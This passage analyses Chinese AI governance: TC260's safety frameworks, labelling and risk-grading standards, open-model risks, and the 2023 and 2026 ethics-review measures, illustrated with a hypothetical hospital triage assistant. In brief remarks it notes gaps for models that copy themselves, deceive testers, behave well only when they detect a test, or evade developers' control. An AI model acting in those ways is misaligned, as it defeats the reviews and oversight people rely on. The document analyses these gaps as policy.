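The January 2025 plan covers both existing and future standards. Labelling is an example of a framework item that became a binding rule. In 2024 TC260 called for visible and hidden labels that would let users identify AI output, and Sheehan and Singer found that labelling standards had taken effect by October 2025. The main one has the prefix GB, which marks a mandatory national standard in China, while GB/T marks a recommended one.

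The standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a GB/T, or recommended, standard. The Standardization Administration of China and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. A developer that ignored it would probably still struggle to enter the market, because it covers the same subject as the February 2024 technical document that regulators already used when they registered chatbots. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

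The July 2026 draft develops risk grading. TC260 invited organisations to help write it ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, and published it less than ten months later, on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, intelligence and task, which may be content generation, decision support or autonomous control. The grade then depends on the probability of each risk and the severity of its impact. There are again five levels, and the highest one that applies becomes the overall grade.

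This supplies part of the rule the framework lacked. If the triage assistant posed a low risk of leaking data but a major risk of delaying emergency care, its overall grade would be major. Assessors would still have to judge probability and severity, and could disagree about both. Scale is no longer a dimension for classifying applications, though it would presumably affect severity.

It is unclear when the draft will become a standard. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and takes the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists the same date. The year may be an error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release, and 60 days is a far more common consultation period.

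TC260 also writes practice guides, which are quicker to produce and carry less weight. TC260 describes them in its January 2026 draft guide to AI application security as standards-related technical documents that offer practical guidance. The drafters of that guide included two state banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and data centres under the ministries or commissions for health, education and emergency management. This is some evidence that sector regulators are taking part, as requested in the framework. In April TC260 consulted on a companion guide to ethical security. The guide applies to developers, service providers and users, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). In July TC260 sought participants to draft guides for finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

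The framework may affect companies even where no standard exists. Wen Yuheng told China's state broadcaster that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise businesses.

### The weakness on open models

Many leading Chinese developers release open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. TC260 warned that flaws in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposed, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying", was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

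The criticism is fair, and it extends to other parts of the framework. Assessment can find a flaw before release but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Developers cannot use a one-click control on a model running on someone else's computer, and criminals will not register modified versions. TC260 acknowledges much of this in Framework 3.0, where it writes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It does not treat closed models as safe either, because outsiders struggle to audit them.

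TC260 has since gone further than assessment. Framework 3.0 calls for stronger safety management in the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain, according to excerpts China Daily printed from Wen's interview with the state broadcaster. In the full interview, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that the new version sets out prohibited conduct and red lines for downloading and using open models. Red lines give companies and their lawyers definite rules to follow, but they will do less to deter people who already intend to break the law. Because the framework is voluntary, its red lines have force only where a law or regulator backs them.

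Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that thin measures matter less when officials can revise them quickly. Wen describes three versions in three years as governance by small, fast steps, and with the labelling standards TC260 turned a proposal into a binding rule within about a year. But the grading standard was still a draft when Framework 3.0 replaced the version that had called for it. A revised standard can also improve only the next release of an open model, not the weights that people have already downloaded. China also has reasons not to restrict those releases too tightly. In Framework 1.0, TC260 recommended open-source AI to help secure the country's supply chain against foreign export controls.

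## Ethics review and the safety supervision the Third Plenum called for

A check before release matters most for open models, because developers cannot withdraw them afterward. Ethics review takes place while a project is being planned and, unlike the framework, is compulsory for certain kinds of work.

### The 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures

The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, issued in 2022 by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, outlined the policy. Research should serve human wellbeing, respect the right to life, treat people fairly, keep risks under reasonable control and be open about what it involves. Institutions would review their own work, and the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee would draw up a list of high-risk activities. Activities on the list would have to be registered and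 reviewed further by experts.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, turned the outline into a procedure with the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. An institution that works in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not define "sensitive", so a company largely decides whether it needs a committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the institution.

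The leader of a project first assesses its ethical risks and, if it falls within the rules, applies to the committee. The application covers:

- the purpose and plan of the work;
- the likely ethical risks, with measures to control them and an emergency plan;
- funding, conflicts of interest and the researchers' experience;
- consent forms and the sources of any data, samples or animals;
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

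At least five members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or reject it, normally within 30 days. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee. The committee rechecks approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. Two members can review a project by a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up.

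For algorithms and models, the committee considers whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Controllability was therefore already a matter for ethics committees almost a year before TC260 listed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk in Framework 1.0. This may be another reason for that classification, which looks odd in English.

### Expert re-review and penalties

Seven activities also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biomedical, such as basic research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI or systems that may use it:

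- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The institution's own committee must approve such a project first. The responsible ministry or provincial department then appoints at least five experts, none from that committee, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The panel can only approve or disapprove, and the applicant should normally receive the decision within 30 days. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months.

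The list reflects official priorities in 2023. It covers influence over public opinion but has no entry for models that copy themselves, deceive their testers or help to design weapons. A company training a powerful general-purpose model for its own research might still need an ordinary review, but it would need outside experts only if the model fitted one of the three descriptions. A developer could argue that a model with no particular use is not "for" a situation involving safety risks.

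Penalties are the weak part of the procedure. Forging documents, starting without approval and going beyond the approved plan are violations, but MOST set no fines of its own and referred to the penalties in other laws. The 2022 opinions were more concrete, allowing authorities to stop the work, recover grants, withdraw honours and temporarily bar a researcher from publicly funded projects. Party members also face Party discipline. Most of these penalties would matter more to a university professor than to a private AI company that receives no public money. The institution is also the first to investigate suspected violations within it, unless it or its managers are the suspects, in which case a higher authority does so.

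### The AI measures of 2026

AI has had its own version of these rules since spring 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), together with the CAC and nine other bodies, released the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) for comment on 7 August 2025. The final measures date from 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that MIIT announced them on 3 April as a joint text of ten departments. They took effect on the day of issue.

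The final rules are tighter than the draft on several points, judging by the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The departments made privacy a separate subject of review and moved human wellbeing from the end of the list to the beginning. The draft required a committee only where an institution had "the necessary prerequisites", while the final text refers back to the 2023 duty. For penalties, the draft named only the law on scientific progress, and the final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

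One change, however, narrows what applicants must assess. The draft required them to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology. The final version mentions only the expected application, although it adds monitoring and early warning to the plans an applicant must submit. An ethics committee can still ask about misuse, but applicants no longer have an express duty to raise it, even though TC260 considers misuse one of the main sources of AI risk.

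The measures also allow provinces and ministries to set up service centres, which review projects for institutions that have no suitable committee. A centre may also conduct expert re-reviews, but not of a project it has already reviewed, a safeguard the draft did not include. According to an explanation in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, the support measures are meant to address companies' lack of technical means, standards and tools, and to lower costs for small firms. Much of this has yet to be built. In May MIIT began a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

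Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called the measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of China's existing ethics rules. That description is fair, because the three AI activities that need re-review match those listed in 2023 almost word for word. Authority has shifted more than procedure. MOST still coordinates ethics supervision overall, but MIIT now leads on AI, and the two ministries jointly control a re-review list that MOST used to publish alone.

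Geopolitechs goes further, writing that every AI developer must have a committee and submit proof of ethics review when it files an algorithm with the authorities. The articles support neither claim, because the duty to have a committee still depends on the 2023 condition about sensitive research and no article mentions proof at filing.

Article 26 allows filing to replace part of the review. If a system already needs registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and that process includes ethical requirements, the developer may not need expert re-review. This could exempt a large share of the systems that influence public opinion. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, explains that recommendation services with such influence must already file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. The filing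 authority may therefore make the final decision, and outside ethics experts may never review the project.

### Links with the framework

In Framework 1.0, the first version, TC260 asked for AI ethics review standards (section 5.4) and told developers to conduct ethics reviews (section 6.1(a)). The instruction to developers mostly repeated a duty many already had. The request for standards was more useful, because review committees need an agreed way to judge whether a model is "controllable".

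Two later documents take up that request. MIIT's measures call for national, industry and international standards on AI ethics. TC260 published a guide, *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, on 19 May 2026, a month after consulting on it. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes the guide as a principles-based reference for companies, regulators, testing bodies and industry associations. The guide covers personal information, automated decisions, content labels, algorithms and intellectual property. An ethics committee could use it as a checklist but is not required to.

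The two later versions of the framework have more in common with ethics review in substance. In Framework 2.0, TC260 asked developers to leave the final decision to people, and under MIIT's measures, ethics committees check whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system. Framework 3.0 lists a lack of ethical norms among the factors that make close contact between people and robots risky. Until such norms exist, ethics committees will have to judge these robots case by case.

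The two systems still work differently:

| | Ethics review | AI Safety Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research or development that may pose ethical risks | Any development, deployment or use of AI |
| Timing | Before the work starts, then generally every 12 months, or six for listed activities | All stages, from design to withdrawal |
| Responsible body | MOST overall, MIIT for AI, with other ministries and provinces | TC260, under the CAC's guidance |
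| Who checks | The institution's committee or a service centre, plus outside experts for listed activities | Companies, third parties and regulators |
| Legal force | Binding trial measures, with penalties under other laws | None of its own |

The framework has a wider scope than ethics review but a weaker legal basis. Companies may still have commercial reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng argued in his interview with the state broadcaster, which the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 also carried, that companies that follow the framework voluntarily earn more trust from consumers. That incentive is weakest for research models that consumers never see, so binding ethics review matters most for those models.

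### The triage assistant before an ethics committee

Suppose a hospital and a software company develop the triage assistant described in the discussion of risk grading. Its errors could endanger patients' health, so the project leader applies to the hospital's committee for ethics review and submits details of the training data, algorithm, tests and intended patients.

A good committee would catch problems at this stage. If the training data came mostly from young city residents, members could ask how well the assistant understands an elderly farmer who describes chest pain in dialect. They could require that nurses be able to overrule any suggestion, that the system log its advice, and that the company not reuse patients' descriptions for other products. They could also reject an emergency plan that assumed the hospital would always have spare nurses.

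Outside experts would probably not be involved yet, because an assistant that only advises a nurse is not highly autonomous. They would be involved once the assistant dispatched ambulances by itself, because it would then fit the third AI entry on the list. In a provincial project, however, the department that appoints the experts may belong to the same provincial government that wants the system. The conflict-of-interest rules cover the experts but not this situation.

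The committee is more likely to miss the expansion between the two versions, when the province gives the assistant to every hospital. The model is the same and nurses still decide, but the number of patients rises from 50 a day to 100,000. No entry on the list depends on scale. The project leader must report changes that may affect the risk, so the committee hears about the expansion in time only if the leader recognises that it may do so.

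Annual follow-up is also slow compared with how quickly software can change. At the error rate assumed earlier, one in a thousand, the province-wide assistant would make about 36,500 dangerous suggestions between yearly checks, or about 18,000 between the six-monthly checks for listed activities. An update to the underlying model could raise the error rate the day after a check, and nurses may overrule the assistant less often as they come to trust it.

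Committees also work mainly from documents. An applicant must describe how it tests the system, but the measures do not require the committee to run its own tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would probably pass. TC260's advice on monitoring and emergency controls is better suited to such problems, but it is voluntary. Geopolitechs compares the ethics procedure to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the continuing checks but is weaker for the first decision, which the institution's own committee usually makes.

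### How much of the supervision system exists

The supervision system that the Third Plenum called for now has a basis in national law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that directs the state to improve ethics norms and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. The article also commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power. It brings together ethics and safety supervision, which the Third Plenum Decision had listed as separate tasks. But it is a statement of policy that does not assign any agency to supervise AI or set specific duties for developers.

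Many of those duties exist in other rules, and lawyers who advise companies tend to see the result as a working system. Han Kun concluded in April 2026 that the regulatory system for AI had basically taken shape, citing rules that ran from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to humanlike companion services by 2026. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that authorities have moved from writing rules to active supervision. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a similar shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules in the July 2026 measures on ethics, agents and humanlike AI.

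For services offered to the public, this view is largely right. A company that launches a chatbot in China must register it, test it and label its output, and may also need an ethics review. The rules also refer to one another, so they can work as a system without a single agency or a single law. For example, a violation of the ethics measures can lead to penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, and registration can replace expert re-review.

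The ethics and safety systems do not always fit together. The hospital in the example could answer to MIIT for AI ethics, to the health authorities for its sector and to the CAC if it offered a chatbot to the public. It would also face two risk classifications that were designed separately. TC260's five levels depend partly on how many people rely on a system, but the ethics list does not, so a "major" risk under the framework would not necessarily lead to expert re-review. Responsibility for ethics and safety is also not clearly divided between agencies. MIIT followed its measures with an international AI ethics plan in July 2026, while the CAC and TC260 promote the framework abroad.

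People close to the regulators acknowledge some of these problems. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre told the state broadcaster CNR in September 2026 that coordination across fields needs to be stronger where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, says that defences for AI safety are still exploratory, that testing is getting harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

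It is also hard to show that the Plenum's call produced these rules. The 2026 ethics measures cite the law on scientific progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis. The May 2026 opinions on AI agents, in a translation published by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, begin with the aim of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" programme, which promotes AI use across the economy. Neither text gives the Third Plenum as its reason. Chinese ministries do not always cite the Party decision behind a rule, so there may still be a connection. But several of the main parts of the system, including the 2023 ethics measures and chatbot registration, are older than the Plenum.

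By late 2026, China had several agencies, with partly overlapping rules, supervising public AI services fairly closely. It had much less supervision for powerful models that stayed inside a laboratory. If such a model began to evade its developers' control, the company's own ethics committee would have the clearest duty to examine the project, provided the company had decided that its research was sensitive enough to need one.
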